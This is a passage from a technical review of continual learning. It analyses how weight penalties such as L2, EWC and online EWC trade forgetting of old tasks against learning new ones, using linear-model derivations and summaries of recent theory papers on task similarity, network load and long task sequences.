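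Hiratani's formulas cover transfer and retention. The error left on task 2 after training requires a further derivation from this loss. Let $E=B_2-W_1A_2$ be the mismatch when training on task 2 begins, and let $D=W-W_1$ be the change in the weights. The loss becomes

$$L=\frac{1}{2}\lVert E-DA_2\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert D\rVert^2$$

and setting its slope to zero gives

$$D=E\,(A_2^TA_2+\lambda I)^{-1}A_2^T$$

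When there are far more inputs than hidden variables, $A_2^TA_2$ is close to $N_x/N_s$ times the identity matrix $I$. The correction to the network's output on task 2 is then

$$DA_2\approx\frac{N_x/N_s}{N_x/N_s+\lambda}\,E=\gamma E$$

Training removes a fraction $\gamma$ of the mismatch, leaving $1-\gamma$ of it. The error scales with the square of the mismatch, so the final error is $(1-\gamma)^2$ times the starting error.

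As in the one-weight model, the penalty leaves the same share of the starting error regardless of the task. Similarity affects the remaining error only by changing the starting error, which also depends on how the network learned task 1. Hiratani applies the penalty to both tasks, so the penalty pulls the weights towards zero during task 1, and the error at the start of task 2 is $1-2\gamma\rho_a\rho_b+\gamma^2\rho_a^2$. EWC normally has no penalty on the first task, which makes the starting error $1-2\rho_a\rho_b+\rho_a^2$. The table gives the error left on task 2 at $\gamma=0.5$ in each case. Without any penalty, this error would be zero in every row.

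| Task 2 compared with task 1 | $\rho_a$ | $\rho_b$ | Penalty on both tasks | Penalty on task 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Unrelated features | 0 | any | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same features, partly related rules | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Same features, unrelated rules | 1 | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |

A plain L2 penalty therefore hinders dissimilar tasks more than identical ones, but it hinders tasks most when they share features and differ in their rules, especially when the rules are reversed. Hiratani leaves out negative correlations, but the same algebra with $\rho_a=1$, $\rho_b=-1$ and a penalty applied only to task 2 gives an error of 1, the same as a network that always outputs zero. This is the earlier example of a model that must first return its input and then return the negative.

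When the features are unrelated ($\rho_a=0$), the error of 0.25 brings no gain in retention, because retention is already perfect without a penalty. The L2 penalty protects task 1 from changes that would not have harmed it.

This suggests that the best strength for an L2 penalty depends on feature similarity. Suppose only task 2 has a penalty, and call its starting error $S$. After training, the error on task 2 is $(1-\gamma)^2S$ and, by the same algebra, the error on task 1 is $\gamma^2\rho_a^2S$. Their sum is smallest at

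$$\gamma=\frac{1}{1+\rho_a^2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda=\frac{N_x}{N_s}\rho_a^2$$

The L2 penalty should therefore be weaker when the features overlap less, but its best strength doesn't depend on how similar the rules are. In the one-weight model, distance gave no reason to weaken a penalty that matched the old task's curvature. The L2 penalty doesn't match that curvature, because it resists movement in every direction, including those that task 1 never used. Lowering $\lambda$ only partly compensates for this. With $\rho_a=0.8$ and $\rho_b=0.2$, the best L2 penalty still leaves errors of about 0.31 on task 1 and 0.20 on task 2.

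Hiratani also finds that a very strong L2 penalty lowers retention, because the penalty applies to task 1 as well and stops the network from learning it. The retention measure includes that failure as well as any later forgetting.

### Why the exact Fisher information can avoid the trade-off

For this linear network, a penalty that uses the whole Fisher information matrix is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert(W-W_1)A_1\rVert^2$$

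The penalty measures how much the network's outputs change on task 1's inputs, and is zero if they stay the same. Those inputs occupy only $N_s$ of the $N_x$ dimensions. In the simulated network, the weights for each output can therefore change in 2,970 of 3,000 dimensions without increasing the penalty.

Task 2 can use this space because part of its input pattern is new. Subtracting the part that resembles task 1 leaves $A_2-\rho_aA_1$, which is almost perpendicular to $A_1$. Hiratani's solution, rearranged, attaches the whole correction to that remainder:

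$$W_2=W_1+\frac{N_s}{N_x(1-\rho_a^2)}\,E\,(A_2-\rho_aA_1)^T$$

The added term is approximately zero on task 1's inputs, so the old outputs barely change. On task 2's inputs it gives approximately $E$, the correction needed for that task. Both parts of the loss are then close to zero, so there is no trade-off between them. The solution also does not contain the penalty strength $\lambda$, so any positive value leads to the same weights if training runs for long enough.

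Hiratani derives this result under the condition

$$N_s\ll N_x(1-\rho_a^2)$$

With 30 hidden variables and 3,000 inputs, the right-hand side is 2,250 at $\rho_a=0.5$, 570 at 0.9 and about 60 at 0.99. As the features become more alike, the remainder shrinks, and the network needs larger weight changes to use it. For the same starting mismatch, the change is about seven times as large at $\rho_a=0.99$ as at $\rho_a=0$. A larger change is harmless in a linear model, but in a nonlinear network it could take the weights beyond the region where the quadratic penalty is accurate.

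At $\rho_a=1$ there is no remainder, and the method fails. The two tasks now require different outputs from the same inputs, so the network settles on a weighted average of the two answers. If task 1 had no penalty, and with $\gamma=1/(1+\lambda)$, the errors are

$$\text{task 1: } 2\gamma^2(1-\rho_b), \qquad \text{task 2: } 2(1-\gamma)^2(1-\rho_b)$$

The first follows from Hiratani's retention formula, and the second follows from the same solution for the weights. With unrelated rules and $\gamma=0.5$, both errors are 0.5, the same as under the L2 penalty. Joint training would do no better, so a more accurate curvature estimate cannot help.

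The solution for $W_2$ supports the conclusion that, under the exact penalty, the network keeps task 1 and also learns task 2 in full, provided that the tasks' features differ enough. This is stronger than Hiratani's summary that the penalty improves retention without compromising transfer. Transfer is measured before task 2 begins, so the summary could also be true of a penalty that completely blocked learning of task 2.

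### What the diagonal approximation loses

EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. In the linear model, the full matrix for the weights of one output is $A_1A_1^T$. It has rank $N_s$, so it restricts only $N_s$ independent directions. Its diagonal entry for a given input is the sum of squares of the corresponding row of $A_1$, which is positive for every input that carries any signal. A diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are all positive restricts movement in every direction, so the approximation turns a constraint on 30 directions into a constraint on all 3,000.

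Each diagonal entry is a sum of 30 squared numbers that average 1/30, so all the entries are close to 1 and the diagonal penalty is almost the same as plain L2. The full matrix has a curvature of about 100 in 30 directions and zero in the rest, whereas the diagonal has a curvature of about 1 everywhere. At the same $\lambda$, EWC is therefore about a hundred times too weak in the directions that matter to task 1. Raising $\lambda$ a hundredfold corrects this but adds equally strong resistance in the 2,970 directions that task 1 doesn't use, which hinders new learning much as the L2 penalty does.

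Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this mismatch in *Layers Matter*. With $d$ weights, the strongest curvature in any direction can be up to $d$ times the average diagonal entry, and it reaches that limit when the old task is sensitive to only one direction. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, may come close to this limit. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that a matrix with a single sensitive direction approximates their Fisher information and identifies important weights better than the diagonal does.

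Moser and colleagues also compare a uniform penalty with one that uses each layer's true curvature, both adjusted to cause equal forgetting. Assuming that weights in different layers do not interact, they prove a lower bound on the extra new-task loss under the uniform penalty. The bound grows as the layers' sensitivities become more unequal, and falls to zero when the new task doesn't push the weights in the old task's most sensitive directions. This agrees with the linear model at $\rho_a=0$, where task 1 needs no protection and the best L2 penalty is zero.

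### A test on handwritten digits

Hiratani tested the theory on a modified shuffled-pixel MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units. The hidden variables were each digit's four-bit binary code, which a random matrix turned into ten target numbers. Resampling some of the matrix's entries for the second task lowered rule similarity, and shuffling some of the pixels lowered feature similarity.

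Without a penalty, the results broadly followed the formulas. Unchanged images with new targets gave negative transfer and negative retention, while fully shuffled images with the old targets gave high retention and no transfer. With nearly identical rules, retention was lowest at intermediate feature similarity after 10 passes through the second task's data, as predicted, but this pattern had disappeared after 100 passes.

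The experiment then compared three penalties: plain L2, the diagonal of the Fisher information, and a layer-wise approximation that keeps interactions between weights in the same layer but drops those between layers. The layer-wise version kept retention high over a wide range of penalty strengths and consistently beat L2 across the task similarities tested. The diagonal version performed much more like the layer-wise one than like L2, and was slightly better than the layer-wise one where both did poorly. In a further test at $\rho_a=\rho_b=0.5$, Hiratani varied the penalty strength separately for each layer, and the layer-wise version beat the diagonal one whenever the penalty on the output layer was strong enough.

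The diagonal penalty did much better than the linear theory predicts. Hiratani suggests this is because the hidden layer is sparse. Many hidden units output zero for a given image, so many weights have little influence on the old task and receive an importance close to zero. The diagonal penalty leaves those weights almost free to change, so it behaves more like the low-rank constraint it is meant to approximate.

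Measurements in another small network are consistent with this explanation. De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on two digit tasks and computed the full Fisher matrix for the first task. On a scale where 1 means two matrices are identical apart from overall size, the diagonal scored about 0.09 against the full matrix, and a matrix giving every weight equal importance scored about 0.01. In the linear model with 30 hidden variables and 3,000 inputs, both scores would be about 0.1. The diagonal in the trained network therefore carried information about which weights mattered, though it missed most of the full matrix's structure.

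De Haan and colleagues also compared how much each method forgot when all of them reached 90% accuracy on the new task in the same number of steps. The old task's loss rose most with no penalty, less with the diagonal penalty, and least with the full Fisher matrix. But the tasks shared an output layer, and even with the full matrix, training did not converge on the combined problem of telling all the digits apart.

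Hiratani's digit experiment is weaker evidence on plasticity than on forgetting, because transfer and retention do not include the error on task 2 after training. A penalty can score well on retention by preventing the network from learning anything new. The ranking of the penalties also does not always hold. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) notes that other researchers have often found that equal importance works about as well as Fisher-based importance. One possible reason, based on the linear model, is that the two penalties are nearly the same when the diagonal entries are all of similar size.

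The benchmark first used to support EWC shuffles the pixels of digit images, which changes the features and keeps the rules. Hiratani points out that this is a relatively harmless way for tasks to differ. Success on shuffled digits is therefore weak evidence of how EWC will perform on tasks that attach new outputs to familiar inputs. However, the linear model predicts no forgetting when features are unrelated, whereas Kirkpatrick and colleagues' unpenalised network clearly forgot its first shuffled task. Real images and shared hidden layers create conflicts that the model leaves out.

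### Extensions to networks with hidden layers

Some later work varies task similarity without a weight penalty. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, extended the linear model to any number of tasks and checked its predictions in multilayer and convolutional networks. Final performance was better when consecutive tasks were dissimilar, and when the most typical tasks came last. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) varies feature similarity between two tasks whose output weights have opposite signs, but it restricts the second task to low-rank weight updates.

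*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) separately varies how much two tasks' features overlap and how similarly the tasks use them. Training on the second task reduced accuracy on the first even when the tasks matched completely in both respects. The training had strengthened the shared features without changing their directions, and the first task's output layer made more errors because it was calibrated to weaker features. This does not happen in the linear model, because training on an identical second task leaves the weights unchanged.

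In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined EWC itself in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. As in Hiratani's model, a fixed rule generates the data and the similarity between the two tasks' features is adjustable, but each task has its own output weights. They found that EWC works only if the hidden units specialise during the first task. Suppose a network has two hidden units and the first task needs only one. If one unit learns the whole task, EWC protects that unit's weights, which are important according to the Fisher information, and leaves the other unit free to learn the second task. If both units learn the same thing, their weights are equally important, so EWC cannot protect one unit while leaving the other free.

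In simulations at intermediate task similarity, networks with specialised units had low error on both tasks at penalty strengths of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$. Without specialisation, a strength of 1 prevented most forgetting but also stopped further learning, while a strength of $10^{-6}$ allowed catastrophic forgetting. Whether units specialised depended largely on the network's initial weights, especially on how unequal the output weights were. Two networks that perform equally well on the first task can therefore differ greatly in how much EWC hinders learning of the second, even at the same task similarity.

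## Network size and the failure to learn dissimilar tasks

A network's width and the amount of data in each task also affect whether it has hidden units to spare for a second task. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, study this using statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of large systems from averages over their parts. They find that a very strong weight penalty can make a network fail completely on new examples of a dissimilar task, even though it fits that task's training examples perfectly.

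### The network and its penalty

In the main version of the theory, two tasks share one hidden layer of $N$ units, and each task has its own output layer and $P$ training examples. The network load is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}$$

With 600 examples per task, a network with 1,200 hidden units has a load of 0.5 and one with 300 has a load of 2.

For task 2, the network gets new output weights $a_2$ and leaves the old ones, $a_1$, unchanged. Training minimises

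$$E=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\left(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\right)^2+\frac{1}{2\beta}\left[\frac{\lVert W\rVert^2+\lVert a_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\lambda\lVert W-W_1\rVert^2\right]$$

where $f(x_\mu)$ is the network's output for example $\mu$, $W$ holds the hidden weights and $W_1$ is their anchor. The bracket contains a mild preference for small weights and the weight penalty, which treats all hidden weights equally and does not cover the output weights. The theory does not follow a single training run. It averages over all possible weights, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, and lets $\beta$ go to infinity.

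In that limit, the bracket becomes negligible next to the training error, so the network always fits the training examples exactly. In the linear models, by contrast, a stronger L2 penalty left more error on task 2. Here $\lambda$ only affects which of the many exact solutions the network reaches. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the network reaches the one that changes the hidden weights least. Any harm to new learning therefore appears only on examples the network has not seen.

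Shan and colleagues measure forgetting as the error on task 1's training examples after the network has learned task 2. For new learning they use a ratio:

$$G=\frac{\text{test error on task 2 after learning both tasks}}{\text{test error on task 2 when learned alone}}$$

A value of 1 means that task 1 did no harm, and higher values are worse.

### The similarity measure

The measure of task similarity, $\gamma_{\text{sim}}$, is unrelated to the $\gamma$ that set the penalty strength in the linear model. It requires only the training data of the two tasks and a hidden layer with random weights. Each example produces a list of $N$ hidden activations, which is a vector in an $N$-dimensional space. Let $\Pi_i$ be the matrix that projects onto the directions spanned by the examples of task $i$, and let the rule vector $V_i$ be the output weights that solve task $i$ from these random features.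 Then

$$\gamma_{\text{sim}}=\frac{1}{P}\text{Tr}(\Pi_1\Pi_2)+\cos(V_1,V_2)-\frac{V_1^T\Pi_2V_1}{\lVert V_1\rVert^2}$$

- $\text{Tr}(\Pi_1\Pi_2)/P$ is the feature overlap. It is 1 if the two tasks' examples span the same directions and 0 if those directions are perpendicular.
- $\cos(V_1,V_2)$ is the agreement between the rules. It is 1 for the same rule, 0 for unrelated rules and −1 for opposite ones.
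- $V_1^T\Pi_2V_1/\lVert V_1\rVert^2$ is the share of task 1's rule vector, by squared length, that lies in directions that task 2's examples also use. Subtracting it means that overlap in the features task 1 relies on lowers the similarity unless the rules agree too.

| Task 2 compared with task 1 | Feature overlap | Rule agreement | Share of old rule | $\gamma_{\text{sim}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
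| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same features, unrelated rules | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same features, opposite rules | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Unrelated features and unrelated rules both give a similarity of zero, although they had very different effects in the linear model.

The last row is doubtful. Shan and colleagues take a negative value to mean that the network fails on task 2 at every load above 1. But a network with a separate output layer can learn opposite labels by reversing the signs of $a_2$. Reversing both the labels and $a_2$ leaves every term of $E$ unchanged, so the hidden weights and both errors must be the same as for identical tasks. In a preprint with the same title, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025) derive the measure with the cosine squared, which gives opposite rules a similarity of 1, as this symmetry requires. None of their experiments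 reversed all of a task's labels.

### Three regimes under a very strong penalty

When $\lambda$ is very large, the outcome depends on whether the load is below 1, between 1 and a critical value $\alpha_c$, or above $\alpha_c$.

| Load | Hidden layer during task 2 | Forgetting of task 1 | New examples of task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha<1$ | Does not change | None | Learned, but poorly near $\alpha=1$ |
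| $1<\alpha<\alpha_c$ | Changes without affecting task 1's outputs | None | Fails |
| $\alpha>\alpha_c$ | Changes in ways that affect task 1's outputs | Some | Learned |

Below a load of 1, there are more output weights than examples. The new output layer can fit task 2 on its own, so the hidden layer and task 1's outputs do not change. Learning task 2 is then ordinary linear regression, which becomes unstable as the number of examples approaches the number of adjustable weights. In the solution that Shan and colleagues derive, with suitably scaled data, fitting the labels contributes $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to the average squared output weight. This contribution is 1 at a load of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Large output weights magnify small differences between new and training examples, so the test error also grows without limit as the load approaches 1.

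When the load is above 1, the output layer cannot fit all the labels on its own, so the hidden layer has to change. Shan and colleagues found that forgetting still stays at zero until the load reaches $\alpha_c$, although they had expected this change to cause it. This happens because the changes in the hidden activations cancel out when the old output weights combine them. The drawback is that the ratio $G$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ rises, which they call "catastrophic anterograde interference" (anterograde means that earlier learning harms later learning).

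The new output weights blow up because the penalty restrains changes to the hidden weights but not the size of the output weights. Suppose the network has to add 1 to its output, and does so by changing one hidden activation by $d$ and multiplying it by an output weight $a$. Then $ad=1$, and with $\sigma=1$ the cost is

$$\frac{1}{2}\lambda d^2+\frac{1}{2}a^2=\frac{\lambda}{2a^2}+\frac{a^2}{2}$$

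which is lowest at $a^2=\sqrt\lambda$. At $\lambda=10^4$, the cheapest solution is a hidden change of 0.1 and an output weight of 10. At $\lambda=10^8$, it is 0.01 and 100. The average squared output weight in the full theory grows as $\sqrt\lambda$ too, although there the hidden change does not shrink to nothing. The products come out right on the training examples. But when a new example's activation differs by 0.01 from what the network has fitted, an output weight of 100 turns the difference into an error of 1, as large as the label itself.

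In this middle regime the hidden layer also learns nothing useful for task 2. Shan and colleagues show that the learned similarities between the layer's activations depend on task 2's inputs but not on its labels.

Above $\alpha_c$, the output weights stay bounded however large $\lambda$ becomes. This is probably because the network must fit so many examples per hidden unit that enlarging the output weights no longer reduces the change needed in the hidden layer. The hidden layer adapts to the new labels, and the network generalises on task 2. The hidden layer's changes no longer cancel in task 1's outputs, so the network partly forgets task 1.

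### Where the boundary lies

The similarity of the tasks determines the boundary between failing and learning task 2:

$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{sim}}^2}$$

Shan and colleagues tested this on shuffled-pixel MNIST. They randomly split the ten digits into two groups, and the network had to tell the groups apart. Task 2 used the same images and labels, but with a fraction of the pixels shuffled. Shuffling 5% of the pixels gives a similarity of 0.81 and a predicted boundary at $1/0.81^2$, or about 1.5. Shuffling 15% gives a similarity of 0.56 and a boundary at about 3.2. A network with 300 hidden units and 600 examples per task has a load of 2, so it should learn the 5% task but fail on the 15% task. The measured errors changed abruptly at the predicted loads.

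Making the network wider doesn't always help it learn. With 600 examples and 15% of the pixels shuffled, a network with fewer than about 188 hidden units learns task 2 but forgets some of task 1. Between 188 and 600 units, it forgets nothing but fails on task 2. It needs more than 600 units, and preferably many more, to remember task 1 and also learn task 2.

As $\gamma_{\text{sim}}$ approaches zero, $\alpha_c$ goes to infinity, so a network with any load above 1 fails on task 2 if the penalty is strong enough. The same holds when $\gamma_{\text{sim}}$ is negative. Even with the squared cosine, it can be negative when the two tasks share few features overall but task 1 relies mainly on the shared ones. For example, a feature overlap of 0.3, unrelated rules and a shared portion of 0.9 give $\gamma_{\text{sim}} = -0.6$.

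Shuffling all the pixels gives a similarity close to zero. In the linear model, this change of features was relatively harmless under the exact Fisher penalty. Here a uniform penalty restrains the whole hidden layer, and it prevents the network from learning fully shuffled tasks, among others, at every load above 1.

At high loads, a network should fail only on very dissimilar tasks. A network with 1,500 hidden units trained on all 60,000 MNIST images has a load of 40. If the formula held at that load, the network would fail only on tasks with a similarity below about 0.16.

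The formula also fitted two other kinds of task. For pairs of tasks that mixed the same digits in different proportions, with similarities of 0.81 and 0.57, it put the boundaries at about 1.5 and 3.0, again close to where the errors changed. The broadest test used CIFAR-100 images with random labels and varied how many images two tasks shared and how many labels changed. Shan and colleagues located the boundaries by finding where forgetting changed fastest, and these lay on the predicted curve. Because random labels leave nothing to generalise, they measured test error on training images with added noise, so the digit tasks are better evidence about new learning.

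### What a weaker penalty achieves

The failure occurs at very large $\lambda$, so Shan and colleagues also calculated what happens as $\lambda$ falls. They used a load of 3 and two pairs of fully dissimilar tasks: MNIST followed by MNIST with all pixels shuffled, and two tasks made from entirely different digits. As $\lambda$ fell, forgetting rose steadily and the error on task 2 fell steadily. They then divided the error on each task by the error from learning that task alone, and looked for the $\lambda$ that minimised the larger of the two ratios. At an intermediate value, both ratios were close to 1, meaning the network performed about as well on each task as if it had learned only that one.

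This is possible because the network has enough weights overall, even at a load of 3. Each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, and only three training examples per task to fit. But the network has too few output weights to solve task 2 from the old features. A moderate penalty lets the hidden layer form the features it needs while still favouring solutions near the anchor. Consistent with this explanation, the hidden activations grouped both tasks' images by label at the best $\lambda$, but only task 1's at very large $\lambda$.

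The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore cause complete failure on a dissimilar task even when the network has room for both tasks. But finding the best $\lambda$ in this way requires test examples from the old task, which may no longer be available in continual learning. The experiment also covers only fully dissimilar task pairs, so it does not show how the best $\lambda$ changes with similarity.

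Results for shared output layers suggest caution in relaxing the penalty. With these layers, Shan and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ greatly reduced forgetting when all the pixels were shuffled, but made little difference when only 5% were, because the network forgot little anyway. When tasks are dissimilar, a strong penalty may do the most harm to new learning but also protect the old task most.

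### Checks with gradient descent and EWC

Because networks aren't trained in practice by averaging over all possible weights, Shan and colleagues repeated the digit experiments with gradient descent and an explicit L2 penalty on the hidden weights. They used 600 examples per task and trained long enough to approximate the smallest possible change. With one hidden layer, the boundary closely matched the formula on both kinds of digit task. With two hidden layers, the same three regimes appeared, and the failing regime extended slightly beyond the predicted boundary.

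They also ran online EWC, which keeps a single running total of importance weights and moves the anchor after every task. This comparison provides little evidence about whether EWC causes the same failure, because it used shared output layers, for which the paper has a separate theory with its own similarity measures, and reported only accuracy on the first of 15 fully shuffled tasks. Online EWC that weighted all earlier tasks equally retained the first task about as well as plain L2 did, and about as well as the theory predicted. A version that kept only the latest task's importance weights did worse.

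EWC with task-specific outputs meets one condition for the failure, because a new output layer has no old values to protect and its weights can grow freely. But EWC barely constrains hidden weights of low importance. If enough of these are useful for task 2, the network can form new features without relying on huge output weights. Whether it has enough of them may depend on how much its hidden units specialised during task 1, as Jarvis and colleagues found. Shan and colleagues leave penalties that assign unequal importance to weights for future work.

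Chaudhry and colleagues found that EWC hindered new learning far more with a shared output layer than with task-specific ones. Shan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On tasks made from different digits, $G$ stayed near 1 with a shared output but rose well above 1 with task-specific outputs as the load increased. The results probably differ because Shan and colleagues' shared output is a single number that both tasks reuse, so the network never has to distinguish all the digits, and because the penalty in that version also covers the output weights, which keeps them from growing very large.

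### Wider networks, intermediate data and bounded outputs

Shan and colleagues suggest making the network wide enough to bring the load below 1. The penalty then causes no forgetting, and $G$ stays close to 1 if the load is low enough. However, $G$ compares the network with one of the same kind that learns task 2 alone, and in the limit of very wide networks, that second network also relies on essentially random hidden features. $G$ therefore does not measure what either network could have gained by learning better features.

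Another remedy is to make the change between tasks gradual. Shan and colleagues inserted datasets that mixed examples from both tasks, with a rising share from task 2. A single intermediate dataset lowered $\alpha_c$, which shrank the failing regime. The benefit was larger for less similar tasks. Using up to three intermediate datasets helped further in the gradient-descent simulations. But this method needs task 1's data during later training, and weight penalties are meant to avoid that need.

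Limiting the size of the output weights would address the cause of the failure more directly. Shan and colleagues suggest this only as a way the brain might avoid the problem. In the example with $ad=1$, capping the output weight at 10 would force a hidden change of at least 0.1, no matter how large $\lambda$ became.

Other studies of width mostly concern forgetting. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which widening a network always reduced forgetting, and a theoretical argument that the gains shrink as width grows. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds that extra width helps only when it reduces how much the hidden features change during training. This is consistent with the regime below a load of 1, where the hidden layer does not change. The same paper also finds a transition that depends on task similarity,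 but it is from low to high forgetting, not from learning a new task to failing to learn it.

None of this directly tests $\alpha_c=1/\gamma_{\text{sim}}^2$ in larger networks. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) treats the theory as a description of network behavior, not a training method. For practical use, the main gaps are depth, unequal importance weights and longer task sequences. The boundary formula covers two tasks of equal size and one hidden layer, and its derivation uses an approximation that is exact only for linear networks.

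## Penalty strength over long sequences of tasks

In a sequence of more than two tasks, each finished task adds a constraint on the weights, and together these constraints determine how far the next task can move them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed handling a third task either with separate penalties for tasks A and B or with one merged penalty, since the sum of two quadratics is also quadratic. Either way, the weights are pulled toward the values learned for each earlier task.

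Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, pointed out that this counts task A twice. The penalty for A was already holding the weights back while the network learned B, so the anchor for B reflects both tasks. Applying the Bayesian approximation consistently gives a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, that sums the importance from all earlier tasks:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\Big(\sum_{t<k}\lambda_tF_{t,i}\Big)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{k-1,i})^2$$

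Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, added a decay factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and called the result online EWC. The penalty for task $k$ uses the importance $\delta F^*_{k-1}$, and after the task the running total becomes

$$F^*_k=\delta F^*_{k-1}+F_k$$

With $\delta=1$, this is Huszár's penalty. A smaller $\delta$ makes the importance of old tasks fade, which Schwarz and colleagues consider necessary because a network of fixed size has to make space for new tasks.

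A model with one weight shows the differences. Suppose that tasks A, B and C have their lowest losses at 0, 6 and 9, that every loss has a curvature of 1, and that $\lambda=1$. After task B, the weight is at 3 under the first two methods and at 4 under online EWC with $\delta=0.5$. Training on task C then gives:

| Method | Penalty during task C | Final weight | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Total |
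|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original EWC | $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2+\frac{1}{2}(\theta-3)^2$ | 4 | 8 | 2 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Huszár's correction | $(\theta-3)^2$ | 5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 21 |
| Online EWC | $0.375(\theta-4)^2$ | 6.86 | 23.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 26.2 |

Huszár's version finds the weight with the lowest total loss. Under the original penalties, task A has three times as much influence on the final weight as task B. Huszár notes that a larger $\lambda$ for later tasks can offset this bias, so researchers who tune $\lambda$ may never notice it.

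Huszár's correction changes the penalty's anchor but not its strength. If all tasks have equal importance, the combined importance before task $k$ is $k-1$ times that of a single task, with or without the correction. With the correction, the weight moves $1/k$ of the distance from its latest value to the new optimum, which is half the distance for the second task and 1% for the hundredth. With the original penalties, it ends up $1/k$ of the way from the average of the old anchors to the new optimum. Under online EWC, the combined importance levels off, so the weight always moves at least $1-\delta$ of the distance from its latest value to the new optimum, or 5% when $\delta=0.95$.

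Implementations of the decay differ. Shan and colleagues and *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) do not decay the latest task's importance in the next penalty. In the example, this would make the final weight 5.4. With $\delta=0$, their version still protects the latest task, whereas the penalty of Schwarz and colleagues disappears.

Online EWC also rescales each task's Fisher information so that all tasks count equally. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* rescales it to the first task's average, because scaling every task to an average of 1 would have changed the penalty's effective strength by several orders of magnitude.

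### Early tests on long sequences

Most earlier tests of EWC covered no more than about ten tasks. In *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) trained networks on 100 shuffled-pixel MNIST tasks. The networks had two hidden layers of 2,000 units and could reach 98.5% accuracy on any single task. The table gives mean accuracy over all tasks so far.

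| Training | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.5% | 19.1% |
| EWC | 95.3% | 70.8% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.0% | 82.3% |

These averages reflect both forgetting and poor learning of new tasks. For Synaptic Intelligence, Masse and colleagues also recorded accuracy on each new task. As importance accumulated, the weights changed less during each task, and accuracy on the new task fell.

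The network still had enough capacity for all 100 tasks. When Masse and colleagues switched off a different random 80% of the hidden units for each task, EWC averaged 95.4% accuracy over the whole sequence. Each task then used only a small part of the network, so many weights kept a low importance and could still change. With Synaptic Intelligence, the weights between the hidden layers moved almost seven times as far on the hundredth task with gating as without it. Gating also identifies the current task, but a simple task signal alone raised EWC's average only to 87.3%.

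A hundred accumulated penalties did much less harm in another of their experiments, which divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 100 tasks. With task-specific outputs, EWC averaged 54.9% accuracy after the last task. Networks that started afresh on each task, with no earlier tasks to retain, averaged 56.5%. The early layers had been trained on other photographs and then frozen, so every task used the same general features.

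Schwarz and colleagues attribute poor learning of new Atari games to accumulated penalties, but their results only partly support this. After one earlier game, EWC reached 55% of the score of a network trained on the new game alone, and after five it reached 54%. Online EWC, which decays older penalties, went from 53% to 57%, and training without a penalty went from 117% to 98%. Learning was clearly much worse with the penalty, but most of the shortfall was already present after one earlier game, and the decay made no clear difference.

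The 2025 overview *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* presents *Progress & Compress* as a response to over-constrained weights. That method frees new learning by using a second network, which learns each game without any penalty before training transfers the result to the protected network.

Moving the anchor can also increase forgetting if training stops early, because the new anchor then reflects the older tasks less accurately. Schwarz and colleagues saw this in a very small network trained on five shuffled-digit tasks. With 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, the original EWC was more accurate than online EWC. With 10,000 steps, the original EWC's pull toward the earliest weights made the most recent tasks harder to retain.

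### Why longer sequences can call for stiffer penalties

A model can do better by changing its weights less on each task if the tasks are noisy versions of the same problem. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, prove this for a linear model that learns $T$ tasks in turn. Each task has $n$ examples with $d$ random features, where $n \le d$. The correct weights for each task vary independently around a shared mean $w^*$, and the labels contain random noise. The model starts with all weights at zero and uses a plain L2 penalty towards its previous weights, with the same $\lambda$ for every task. Its error is the squared distance between its final weights and each task's correct weights, averaged over all tasks.

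They find that the best $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $T/\ln T$, where $T$ is the length of the task sequence. A longer sequence therefore calls for a stronger penalty from the first task onwards, not one that increases during the sequence.

The one-weight model shows where this law comes from. Let the optimum of each task be $m$ plus random noise with variance $v$, and let every loss have a curvature of 1. On each task the weight covers a fraction $q=1/(1+\lambda)$ of the distance to that task's optimum. For small $q$, the expected squared distance from $m$ after $T$ tasks is approximately

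$$m^2e^{-2qT}+\frac{vq}{2}$$

The first term is the part of the starting error that the model has not yet removed, and it shrinks if the weight moves more on each task. The second is the error from chasing noise, which shrinks if the weight moves less. The sum is lowest when

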